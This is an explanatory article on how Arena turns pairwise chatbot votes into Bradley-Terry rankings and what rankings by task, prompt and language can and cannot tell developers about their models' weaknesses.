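# What Preference Rankings of Chatbots Can Tell Developers About Improving Their Models

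## How do users' votes become a ranking of chatbots?

Arena is a website where people put a question to two AI chatbots at once, read both answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the answer they prefer. The company that runs it turns millions of these votes into one score per model and publishes an aggregate ranking, which lists the models in order of score. Someone choosing a chatbot can use this ranking directly, but a developer who wants to fix a chatbot needs to know more than its rank. How much more a developer can learn from the votes depends on how Arena collects them and how much of their information remains after the company combines them into scores.

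### The platform and its battles

The site opened in spring 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a project of LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. The first leaderboard covered one week of votes, and Vicuna-13B, a model built by LMSYS, ranked first with a score of 1169. The project moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) attributed the move to a wish for more independence. The project later became a company, which announced the shorter name Arena on January 28, 2026.

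As of November 22, 2026, Arena's text ranking alone used 9,241,799 votes to rank 427 models (Arena, 2026). Vicuna-13B was 393rd. The investment research firm Sacra estimated that the site had 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026, twice as many as in January.

The rankings are built from battles, in which a person sees two models' answers to the same prompt and votes. In Arena's version, described in *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the user types a prompt and two unnamed models answer it. The user can vote at once or send follow-up prompts to the same pair first. The user can pick a winner, call a tie, or reject both answers as not good enough, an option usually labeled "both bad". After the vote, the site reveals both names and draws new models for the next turn.

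According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking uses only votes that people cast while the models are still anonymous, so it excludes votes from the mode in which users choose the two models themselves. Arena also filters the remaining votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a limit on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and a filter for conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which removes less than 4%. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

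Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard, and that Arena also sells evaluations to labs and other companies. Arena's standing policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows a developer to enter an unreleased model under a codename, including several variants of it. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each, reports the results privately and shares conversation data from the test. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model.

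### The Bradley-Terry model

The first leaderboard used Elo, the rating system of competitive chess. After every game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. The ratings therefore depend on the order of the games. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over the years, but makes much less sense for a fixed version of a chatbot. According to the University of Michigan (2025), the site switched in December 2023 to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter.

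The Bradley-Terry model gives each chatbot one number, its strength, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths. In rating points, the chess-style scale on which Arena publishes its scores, and with R(A) standing for model A's rating, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or 90.9%. Only differences matter, so adding 50 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction as it was. Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1000 to bring them into the range familiar from chess, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". (The factor is 400 if the strengths count powers of ten. For strengths in natural logarithms it is about 173.7.)

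The strengths are estimated with logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each battle becomes a row of data with +1 in the column of one model, −1 in the column of its opponent and zeros everywhere else. The outcome is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. At the solution, each model's predicted wins, summed over all its battles, equal its actual wins, which makes small cases easy to check by hand.

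Extra columns in the regression can account for influences on votes other than the models' strength. Since March 2026 Arena has converted 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and since May it has counted those votes. Arena found that these voters favored the answer on the left and also favored a model from the same organization as the one that had written the earlier turns, so it gave each bias its own coefficient. Style control likewise adds coefficients for features such as answer length and formatting, to estimate a model's strength with those features held equal.

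Ties are harder to handle because the basic formula has no place for them. The usual fix is to credit each model with half a win, as the ranking library Evalica does by default. Arena's scores are consistent with this method. In its mid-November 2026 table, the first model leads the tenth by 29 points. In a version without ties, the lead is 36 points and the leading models have about a quarter fewer votes. Half-wins would shrink the lead by roughly that much, since a quarter of the votes would each count as an even split. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) objects to forcing ties into a model of wins and losses. It instead gives each pair of chatbots a threshold, and a tie is the likely vote when the difference between the two falls below it.

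For a developer, the "both bad" votes are the bigger loss. A user who rejects both answers has found a prompt on which two models failed, which a developer would want to know about. But the vote favors neither model, and the ratings reflect only differences between models, so it cannot lower both ratings. The ranking therefore treats two bad answers the same as two good ones.

### A worked example with three models

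Suppose that models A, B and C meet in 1,000 battles per pair, with the results below. The last column anticipates the fit.

| Pair | First model wins | Second model wins | Ties | First model's share, ties as half | Share under the fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% | 58.5% |
| B against C | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% | 58.5% |
| A against C | 550 | 250 | 200 | 65% | 66.5% |

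With ties as half-wins, A has 600 + 650 = 1,250 wins from its 2,000 battles, B has 1,000 and C has 750. Put B at 1000 points. The results are symmetrical, so A must lie as far above B as C lies below it. Call that distance d. A's predicted wins have to add up to 1,250:

1,000 × P(lead of d) + 1,000 × P(lead of 2d) = 1,250

Setting d to 60 gives about 1,252 wins, slightly too many, and setting it to 59.6 gives 1,250. Rounded to whole numbers, the ratings are 1060 for A, 1000 for B and 940 for C.

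The win rates predicted from these ratings are each off by 1.5 percentage points, and no other set of ratings would match all three results. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1 and B beats C at the same odds, the model requires A to beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69.2% of the time. But A won only 65% of the votes against C. Perhaps C is good at something that A does badly. Someone who sees only the three ratings can't tell that the discrepancy exists.

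The ratings also depend on how many times each pair of models has met. If A and C had met only 100 times, with A still winning 65%, the regression would give more weight to the two pairs with more votes and return ratings of 1068, 1000 and 932. Vote counts are routinely uneven on Arena. New models start with few votes, retired models cannot gain any, and the April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allowed for showing new and leading models more often. The research that the University of Michigan reported in July 2025 found Bradley-Terry rankings accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and favored Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, for uneven data.

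That same month Arena began to weight battles in inverse proportion to how often the two models meet. In the example, each battle between A and C would count ten times, and the ratings would return to 1060, 1000 and 940. Weighting makes the ratings less precise, because 100 votes counted as 1,000 still provide only 100 votes' worth of evidence, and Arena's confidence intervals widened.

A confidence interval is the range of scores compatible with the votes, given that another sample of votes would have come out differently. Arena used to compute it by bootstrapping: draw a new set of votes at random from the real ones, refit the model, repeat many times and see how far the scores spread. In July 2025 it replaced this with a formula from the central limit theorem and found that the two methods agreed closely. The formula estimates the variance of the strengths as

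H⁻¹ V H⁻¹ / n

Here n is the number of battles, H measures how sharply the fit worsens as the strengths move away from their best-fitting values, and V measures how much single votes scatter around the predictions. The standard example in Arena's published package, Arena-Rank, reports 95% intervals, which extend about 1.96 standard errors on either side of each estimate.

Arena uses the intervals to derive a rank spread, the best and worst places a model could hold. Arena defines the best as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above that model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above that model's lower end. In the mid-November table, the leader had 1526 ± 10 points. Two other models had intervals that reached above 1516, so the leader's spread ran from 1 to 3. The tenth-place model, at 1497 ± 5, had a spread from 4 to 21.

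### What a gap in points means

The formula converts any point gap into a win rate. A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of the time, 50 points means 57.1%, and 100 points means 64%. The table applies the formula to Arena's published top ten for November 22, 2026.

| Rank | Model | Score | How often the leader would beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 | 51.0% |
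| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1512 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1512 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 | 52.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1504 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1503 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1502 | 53.6% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1502 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1501 | 53.7% |

Only 26 points separate the first-ranked model from the tenth, which gives the first an expected score of 53.7% when the two meet. With ties counted as half-wins and about a quarter of votes ending in a tie, that means roughly 42 wins, 34 losses and 24 ties for the first-ranked model in a hundred battles. The tenth-ranked model still wins about a third of them. Its 34 wins and 42 losses give its developer 76 separate pieces of evidence about what people liked and disliked, but the rating reflects only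 the balance between them.

### An average over whatever people ask

That balance also depends on which prompts people submit. Arena's users write their own prompts, and each accepted vote enters the same regression, whether the prompt asked for a wedding toast or a database query. A score is therefore an average over tasks, weighted by each task's share of the traffic.

A shift in users' questions can change the ranking even if the models stay the same. Suppose model A wins 60% of coding battles against model B and 45% of all others. If coding makes up 30% of the votes, A wins 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 45% = 49.5% overall and ranks below B. If coding makes up 40%, A wins 51% and ranks above B. In rating points, A is 70 ahead on coding and 35 behind on the rest, and its overall position moves from about 3 points behind to 7 points ahead.

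The two models in this example tie when coding makes up one third of the votes, which is close to the real share. Arena (2026) classifies 3,086,586 of its 9.24 million text votes, or 33.4%, under software and IT services, a category similar but not identical to coding. Two models with this profile would be nearly tied in the aggregate ranking, and a modest change in the mix of votes could put either one ahead.

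The mix of prompts changes over time. When Arena began to count battles from converted one-model chats in May 2026, it noted that these leaned toward longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction following, and warned that scores might shift slightly. A model's rating may therefore rise or fall by a few points after such a change even if the model itself is no better or worse.

### What a developer needs

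A developer first needs to know where the model fails. The developer of A would want to know that the model does well on coding and poorly elsewhere, and then which other kinds of requests it handles poorly. These might be legal questions, conversations in Thai, or any requests that come late in a long exchange. Finding out requires computing results on slices, which are subsets of the votes chosen by a property of the prompt, the conversation or the voter.

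Knowing where a model fails is of limited use to developers unless they also know how it fails. A model can lose a vote on a legal question because it cites a law that does not exist, refuses to answer, or buries a correct answer under six paragraphs of caveats. These problems need very different fixes. A vote records only which answer the user preferred, so someone usually has to read both answers to find out why.

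After changing the training data or the instructions that steer the model, the developer has to find out whether the change helped. Arena's tests of codenamed variants partly serve this purpose, since the same pool of users can judge the old and new versions at the same time. A finding is actionable if it shows where a model fails, how it fails, and whether a given change fixed the failure.

An aggregate score can fail to show that a fix worked. Suppose a developer repairs a weakness on one kind of question, which accounts for 5% of votes, and the model's win rate there climbs from 45% to 55%. Users who ask that kind of question would notice, but the overall win rate would rise by only half a percentage point, worth about 3.5 rating points to a model that was winning half its battles. That gain is smaller than the ± 4 interval typical of models with 40,000 to 60,000 votes in the mid-November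 table.

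## Do rankings by task show where a model is weak?

A fix that raises a model's win rate on one kind of question from 45% to 55% may barely change its aggregate rating, but it raises the model's rating on those questions alone by about 70 points. Arena publishes many such rankings by labeling each prompt by task and running its usual regression on only the votes with a given label. These rankings reveal weaknesses, most clearly in models with very uneven abilities. Many other models rank about the same from task to task, or the differences are too small for the available votes to confirm.

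### How Arena sorts prompts by task

Arena's older labels cover skills such as coding, mathematics, creative writing and instruction following. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, from October 2024, gives a checklist for each. A mathematics prompt, for example, must require calculation or deduction, so "find the derivative of this function" qualifies but "explain what a derivative is" does not. A prompt can have several labels. Arena had more than 2 million prompts by October 2024, too many to label by hand, so the labeling is automated. Simple rules detect code by looking for code blocks and the names of programming languages. For creative writing and other labels that call for judgment, a language model reads each prompt and applies the checklist.

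The labels contain errors. Arena checks each labeling model against a sample of battles that another model has labeled more carefully. For creative writing, the two sets of labels matched on 96.1% of prompts. The labeling model found 96.6% of the creative prompts, but only 66.7% of the prompts it marked as creative were creative according to the more careful labels. Overall agreement was still high because creative prompts are rare; the figures imply that they made up about 7.5% of the sample. A third of the prompts marked as creative are therefore of other kinds, and including them can make a weakness in creative writing look smaller. If a model wins 40% of creative battles and 52% of the others, it will appear to win 44% of creative battles, and a deficit of 70 rating points will look like one of 42.

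Despite such errors, the labels clearly distinguished some models. OpenAI's o1-mini did much better on mathematics and hard prompts than elsewhere, and struggled with creative writing. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern and was notably weak in coding. Combining labels identified weaknesses more precisely. The Chinese model Yi-Lightning was relatively poor at following basic instructions, but less so when the instructions had a creative element. Still, Arena found that the rankings for different categories correlated strongly, and described the differences as "on the smaller side, although not insignificant".

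In November 2025 the company, then called LMArena, added labels for 23 fields of work, adapted from the US government's classification of occupations. Its *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* introduced separate rankings for the eight largest fields. Claude models led in software and mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in writing and the sciences, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored well in medicine and healthcare.

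LMArena also used these labels to estimate what the overall ranking would be if each of the eight fields had equal weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1450 points, followed by the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 with 1445 and o3 with 1441. The intervals were ± 5 to ± 7, so the order of these three was uncertain. LMArena left out the other 15 fields because weighting a small number of votes heavily would have made the scores much noisier.

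### Expert prompts

The same release included a label for expert prompts. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, classifies each prompt by whether it reflects the reasoning and framing of an expert in the field, and about 5.5% qualify. Arena's "hard" label covers about a third of prompts, each of which meets at least six of seven criteria, such as complexity, specificity and domain knowledge. About 70% of expert prompts also have the hard label. The rest tend to be advanced but not technical, such as a question about the misunderstandings and biases behind a railway incident.

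On its help page, Arena (2026) attributes these prompts to "expert contributors". The label can't establish that experts wrote them, because a model assigns it based only on the text of the prompt. One published example is a question about how Kakutani's fixed point theorem helps to prove that Nash equilibria exist, which either an expert or a student might ask.

Expert prompts separate the leading models more widely. Scores based on few votes spread out by chance, so LMArena compared the expert ranking with random samples of the same number of votes. The top 30 models spanned 56 points on average in samples of all prompts, 66 in samples of hard prompts, and 84 on expert prompts. The first model's expected score against the thirtieth is 58% with a 56-point gap and 62% with an 84-point gap. But the expert ranking uses few votes, so its confidence intervals are wide. When the ranking launched,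 the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 1501 ± 26, and at least seven other models had overlapping intervals.

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, from December 2025, compared the general and expert scores of 139 models, with style control applied. Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 had almost the same general score, 1460 and 1465, but they scored 1545 and 1440 on expert prompts, a gap the aggregate ranking doesn't show. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Opus would win 49% of general battles against Grok and 65% of expert ones.

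In the same comparison, "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts than overall, while other models scored 9 points lower. There were large exceptions, though. The non-thinking version of Opus 4.5 gained 85 points, more than its thinking version did, and Google's open Gemma models lost between 33 and 70.

The difference between a model's expert and general scores can fall because its general score rose, even if the model got no worse on expert prompts. Grok 4 scored 22 points higher on expert prompts than it did overall, while the later Grok 4.1 scored 25 points lower. But Grok 4 had 1434 points in the November expert ranking, and Grok 4.1 had 1440 a month later. The newer model seems to have held its level on expert prompts while it improved on everything else. xAI might still want to know why the improvement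 did not extend to expert prompts.

### Seven kinds of web development

"Coding" is itself a broad label. On Code Arena, the part of the site where models build working web pages and applications, one user may ask for a landing page and the next for a chess game. In May 2026 Arena divided this work into seven categories. It analyzed more than 250,000 prompts from five months, used clustering to find recurring kinds of request, and refined the groups by four criteria:

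- **Interpretability:** users, researchers and developers should recognize the kind of task.
- **Coverage:** the categories together should capture most of what users ask for.
- **Statistical robustness:** each category needs enough examples for a reliable ranking.
- **Boundary clarity:** categories should reflect real differences in intent and in the abilities a task requires, although a prompt can belong to several.

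A developer would learn more from narrower categories, but each would have fewer votes. The seven categories Arena chose are all large. The most common, reference-based design, accounts for about 29% of prompts, and even the more specialized simulations category accounts for 15.3%.

| Category | Typical requests | Models that Arena singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-based design | Imitations of a known site or interface, such as a Windows 95 desktop | Muse Spark |
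| Brand, marketing and informational websites | Landing pages, portfolios, blogs | Muse Spark |
| Data and analytics applications | Dashboards, admin panels, trackers | – |
| Consumer products and platforms | Shops, booking sites, social apps | Muse Spark, Gemma 4 31B |
| Gaming | Browser games with rules and scoring | GPT-5.5 High, MiMo-V2.5 Pro |
| Simulations | Physics demonstrations, financial calculators | GPT-5.5 High, MiMo-V2.5 Pro |
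| Content creation and editing tools | Drawing programs, logo makers | MiMo-V2.5 Pro |

Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking ranked high in every category, so its developer would learn little from the breakdown. The breakdown would be more useful to developers whose models' results varied more by category. GPT-5.5 High was especially good at interactive programs, and Meta's Muse Spark at practical websites and products. Google's Gemma 4 31B was more competitive in consumer products than in several other categories.

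Arena also found that the share of prompts making practical requests, such as for marketing sites and dashboards, was growing, while the share asking for games and simulations was shrinking. This shift could lower the overall rank of a model that is good at games, and rankings by category help its developer tell whether demand or the model has changed. In August 2026, Arena began ranking agents by kind of task as well.

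### An independent map of the votes

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Yonsei University tested how much rankings vary by task, using their own categories instead of Arena's. They used a public set of 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. A language model first wrote a short description of what each prompt asked for, so that prompts would be grouped by purpose instead of by wording. The researchers converted the descriptions into vectors and sorted them into 400 clusters. Another language model then arranged the clusters into 53 mid-level categories under eight broad headings. The researchers corrected the result by hand, moving 13% of the clusters and adding 10% of the higher-level categories.

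Jung and colleagues chose 400 clusters as a compromise. More clusters would have had more specific topics but fewer votes each, so the models' intervals would have overlapped more often. To check that their findings did not depend on this choice, they repeated the process with between 100 and 600 clusters. They compared which prompts landed in the categories with the most and least unusual rankings, and found 86% agreement.

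About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, so the aggregate ranking gives a lot of weight to what software developers want and very little to what, say, accountants want. Other clusters contained prompts of little use for evaluation, such as plain greetings.

For each mid-level category, the researchers ranked the models by their share of wins, leaving out ties, and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare that ranking with the overall one. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

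| Category | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering; home maintenance; server and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web frontend | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

Data processing and analysis had the most unusual ranking. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for this task. If developers had looked only at the overall ranking, Anthropic would have missed one of its models' main strengths, and its competitors would have missed a weakness in theirs.

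The largest deviation for a single model was in mathematics, where minimax-m1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, rose from 19th overall to first. It won 138 battles and lost 30, a win rate of 82%. To see whether chance could explain this, Jung and colleagues used a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between two win rates by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

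Here p₁ is the win rate in the category, p₂ the win rate everywhere else, p the overall win rate, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of battles in the category and elsewhere. Values of z beyond about 2 are unusual if the two underlying rates are equal. For minimax-m1 in mathematics, z was above 8, and the model won only about half of its battles elsewhere. Its advantage came mostly from difficult work. It won 95% of battles on solving algebra questions and 92% on advanced number theory.

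### Where the overall order nearly holds

These are the most extreme cases among 53 categories and 53 models. In many others, the ranking was nearly the same as the overall one, and Jung and colleagues noted that many models performed consistently well across categories. This agrees with what Arena found in 2024. If a developer's model is about equally good at everything, a ranking by task would mostly repeat the aggregate ranking.

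Individual models can change rank even when the correlation between two rankings is high. With 53 models, a model typically shifts by about 6 places at a correlation of 0.93 and by about 14 at 0.60 (root-mean-square values, which follow from the definition of Spearman's correlation). The correlation is high partly because the 53 models differ so much in quality. A weak model is likely to rank near the bottom in every category, so the correlation stays high even if the leading models trade places. Developers usually care most about how their model compares with its closest rivals, and the order among close rivals is the least stable.

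But some of the movement must be chance. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would have about 97 battles in each mid-level category, or about 70 without ties. A win rate from 70 battles has a 95% interval of roughly ±12 percentage points, or more than 80 rating points in either direction. The researchers smoothed the win rates to reduce this problem, but a model could easily shift by six places without getting better or worse at the task. Win rates also depend on which opponents a model faced, which the Bradley-Terry model would have corrected for. Chance is a less convincing explanation for three models from the same developer rising together, or for a z-score of 8.

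### Letting users choose the weights

Jung and colleagues concluded that no single set of weights would suit everyone, so they built an interface in which people choose their own. Users select categories from a tree, leave out irrelevant subcategories and double the weight of important ones. The ranking updates with each change. A grid of colored cells shows each model's win rate in each selected category, and clicking a cell brings up example prompts.

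Ten people with experience developing or evaluating AI tried the interface in 45-minute interviews. Each had to choose the best of ten models for a particular purpose, such as customer service or tutoring. One participant expected Claude Opus to be best but found that Gemini Pro did better on the chosen categories. Another found that a seemingly relevant category contained irrelevant subcategories.

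Several participants took sample size into account without using a formula. One dismissed Kimi's 100% win rate in mathematics education because it came from so few votes, and another added related categories to get more votes. A third saw that minimax-m1 did badly at comparing decimal numbers but decided students could do this on their own. A ranking can't show whether such a weakness matters, because that depends on what the model is for.

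The study shows that experienced people can use such an interface sensibly, but it did not test whether they ended up with better models. All ten participants were choosing a model rather than repairing one. The researchers imagine a use closer to development work, in which a team compares ten in-house versions of a tutoring model and picks two to refine. The team would first need enough battles involving those versions to fill the categories it cares about.

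### Prompt-to-Leaderboard: a ranking for each prompt

A ranking for a category still averages over different kinds of prompts. A coding ranking gives limited help to someone who wants a model to write SQL database queries, because it combines votes on SQL with votes on web design and other coding tasks. A ranking for SQL alone would have few votes. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided fixed categories by training a language model to read a prompt and output a strength score for every chatbot, which gives a complete ranking for that prompt.

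The method extends the Bradley-Terry model. Instead of one fixed strength, each chatbot has a strength that depends on the prompt. With θ(A, z) for the strength of chatbot A on prompt z, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B on prompt z) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ(B, z) − θ(A, z)))

Training uses ordinary Arena votes. For each vote, the language model reads the prompt and outputs its strengths, and the formula turns the strengths of the two chatbots in the battle into a predicted chance of each result. The training objective is to make this loss as small as possible, on average over all votes:

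loss = −ln(predicted chance of the result that the voter chose)

The loss is 0.22 when the predicted probability for the actual winner is 80%, and 1.61 when it is 20%. Training adjusts the language model to reduce the average loss. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit minimizes the same average, but it can adjust only one number per chatbot.

Most prompts appear in the data once, with a single vote on one pair of chatbots, which is far too little for a ranking. The language model can still produce one because it learns from similar prompts. If certain chatbots tend to win on questions about database queries, it can predict that they will win on a new question of that kind. Frick and colleagues found that its predictions improved with scale along a power law, as the performance of language models does.

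To rank chatbots for a whole task, a developer can collect prompts of that kind and combine the predictions. Prompt-to-Leaderboard does this by averaging the predicted win rates and then finding the single set of Bradley-Terry strengths that fits them best. The result approximates the ranking that real votes on those prompts would have produced. Averaging the strengths directly would give the wrong answer, because win rate does not rise in a straight line with strength. Suppose chatbot A leads chatbot B by 400 points on half of the prompts and trails by 200 on the other half. The average lead is 100 points, which corresponds to a 64% win rate. But A would win 90.9% of the first half and 24.0% of the second, or 57.5% overall, which corresponds to a lead of only 52 points.

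Developers can use the same procedure to search for a model's weaknesses. They sort a large set of prompts by topic, compute a combined ranking for each topic, and look for topics where the model does worse than on others. Since the prompts don't need their own votes, developers can use requests from their customers and make the topics as narrow as necessary.

Frick and colleagues concluded from Chatbot Arena data that the method captures the differences between models better than the averaged leaderboard does. But its ranking for a single prompt is a prediction, and people may never have voted on a very similar prompt. The language model also can rank only the chatbots in its training data, so a developer can't use it to check a new version until that version has been in enough battles and someone has retrained the system.

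### Routing as a test

One way to test prompt-level rankings is to use them in a router, which sends each prompt to the model predicted to do best. If one model were the best choice for every prompt, no router could beat it. Frick and colleagues built a router from Prompt-to-Leaderboard and entered it on Chatbot Arena, where it reached first place in January 2025.

In February 2026 Arena released a router called Max, which draws on more than 5 million votes. *Introducing Max* reports that a version codenamed theta-hat came first in the aggregate ranking with 1500 points, and also led in coding, mathematics and expert prompts. A faster version scored 1495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Max may be related to *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, although the announcement does not mention it. Theta-hat is the usual symbol for an estimated strength, and Arena's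 *March 2026* (2026) names Evan Frick, the paper's first author, among the researchers who presented Max. In October 2026 Arena released a version for agents, which it says performs at the frontier and costs 37% less than the top models.

The success of these routers is good evidence that different models win on different prompts, and that past votes can partly predict which model will win. It is weaker evidence about quality in general, since Arena's voters supplied both the training data and the votes used to judge the routers. A router also only needs to pick a good model for each prompt, so it can succeed without correctly ranking the models below that one. A developer trying to fix a mid-ranked model needs that lower part of the ranking to be correct.

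### How certain are rankings by task?

Prompt-to-Leaderboard gives a best guess for each model's strength. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, March 2026) examines how far such ranks can be trusted. It uses a much simpler description of the prompt, which makes it possible to calculate the uncertainty. The analysis covers ten models from the collection of votes that Jung and colleagues used, with ten labels for whether a prompt involves code, mathematics, creativity and so on. Each model has a base strength plus an adjustment for every label that applies.

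The method then computes a confidence interval for the difference in strength between each pair of models, adjusted for the number of comparisons. If the interval excludes zero, the order of the two models is resolved; otherwise, it remains open. A model's possible ranks come from counting how many models are resolved as stronger and how many as weaker, much as Arena derives its rank spread.

The table shows the estimated rank of five of the ten models for prompts with a single label, with the 95% range in brackets.

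| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 [1–4] | 3 [2–7] | 3 [2–9] | 3 [1–7] |
| Grok-4 | 5 [3–8] | 1 [1–2] | 1 [1–1] | 2 [1–7] |
| Qwen-Max | 1 [1–4] | 4 [2–9] | 10 [6–10] | 1 [1–7] |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 [1–8] | 7 [2–9] | 5 [2–9] | 4 [1–7] |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 [9–10] | 10 [10–10] | 8 [2–10] | 9 [7–10] |

Most of the ranges are wide, and in mathematics six of the ten models could be first. Claude Sonnet 4 has an estimated rank of 4th in code and 7th in creative prompts, but the ranges are too wide for Anthropic to conclude that it was worse at creative prompts. Amazon could conclude that Nova Pro was near the bottom in code, creativity and mathematics, but a weakness that broad would also show up in the aggregate ranking.

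A few specialized models stand out anyway. On prompts whose only label was specificity, Grok-4 was clearly first and Qwen-Max was 6th at best. The contrast grew when Avelar Menendez and colleagues combined labels. For complex coding tasks, Qwen-Max ranked 2nd (range 1 to 3) and Grok-4 was clearly last. For creative tasks, Grok-4 was clearly first and Qwen-Max ranked 9th (range 4 to 10). These combined results depend on the assumption that the effects of labels add up, so the method can't detect whether Grok-4 handles complexity and code well separately but badly together, or the other way round.

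The researchers also ranked five older models by prompt length, using about 55,000 earlier votes. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one), GPT-4-1106 was clearly first, GPT-4-0613 second and Vicuna-7B last. As prompts grew longer, the ranges of possible ranks widened, and beyond 1,127 tokens any of the five models could have held any rank. At that length the votes were no longer enough to rank the models, so they don't show that Vicuna-7B, by far the weakest on short prompts, is strong on long ones.

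### From a weak category to a faulty answer

Even a clearly resolved rank shows only where a model is weak, not why. Jung and colleagues looked for reasons in data processing, where the Claude models did so well. They gave a language model the prompt and both answers, told it which answer had won, and asked it to explain why. Its explanations consistently credited Claude with handling structured data correctly and precisely. Competitors can investigate this, but the explanation is a guess made after the fact, and a language model told which answer won will usually produce reasons to praise it.

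A plausible explanation for a low rank can be wrong. In another case from Jung and colleagues, the Chinese model Kimi K2 ranked 16 places lower on prompts about political and historical disputes than it did overall, although the sample was small. It also took sides more often than any other model, but that may not explain the low rank. In 81 decided battles that included a one-sided answer, the one-sided answers won 54%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Voters may have disliked something else about Kimi K2's answers, and a developer who trained the model to be more balanced would not have fixed it.

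Web development rankings also don't show why a model loses. A model that ranks low in simulations may write programs that don't run, get the physics wrong, or have unusable controls. Arena has named execution success and visual quality as possible future breakdowns for Code Arena. A category rank shows neither, so the developer still has to open the losing programs and try them.

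## What do rankings by language show?

Arena also publishes rankings by the language of the prompt, so a developer can check whether a model that does well in English also does well in Russian or Japanese. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka et al., 2026) argues that people who write in different languages prefer different models, and that mixing their votes makes the aggregate ranking almost uninformative. But most of its evidence would look the same if everyone had the same preferences, because most languages have very few votes. Arena's rankings for languages with more votes do separate some models, but a low rank can still come from who votes and what they ask, as well as from how well the model handles the language.

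### The case for conflicting preferences

Moondra and colleagues analyzed the same public set of Arena votes as Jung and colleagues. They kept 89,193 decisive votes, in which one model won, and counted 19,375 ties as half-wins. These votes covered 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted a global Bradley-Terry ranking and separate rankings for each language, language family and task, and for combinations such as German creative writing. They required at least 50 votes per group, which produced 389 rankings, including the global one.

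Researchers found that 72% of the decisive votes canceled out, meaning each could be paired with a vote for the other model in the same match-up. The global ranking gave the winning model at least a 70% chance of winning in only 10.3% of votes. Its top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for language families. Grok-4, third overall, fell to 52nd and last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali.

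Rankings for languages and language families seemed far more decisive than the global ranking. They gave higher probabilities to the models that won, and their scores had a spread that Moondra and colleagues describe as two orders of magnitude wider. Rankings by task looked much like the global one. Five of the 389 rankings together "covered" more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. Moondra and colleagues concluded that the votes come from groups with consistent but conflicting preferences, and that language is a major factor dividing these groups.

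### How five rankings can cover 96% of votes

A ranking covers a vote at margin λ if it gave the winning model at least a 1 − λ probability of winning. The five rankings used a margin of 0.35, so the winner needs a predicted chance of at least 65%, or a lead of about 108 rating points. A set of rankings covers a vote if at least one of them does.

Rankings that contain no information at all can pass this test. Suppose someone puts the models in random order and leaves enormous gaps between their scores. This ranking gives every winner a chance of either nearly 100% or nearly 0%, so it covers about half of the votes. Five such rankings all miss a vote with probability 0.5⁵, and together they cover

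1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%

Moondra and colleagues achieved about that with their five rankings. Two rankings are enough to cover every vote if one is the exact reverse of the other, because one of them always ranks the winner above the loser.

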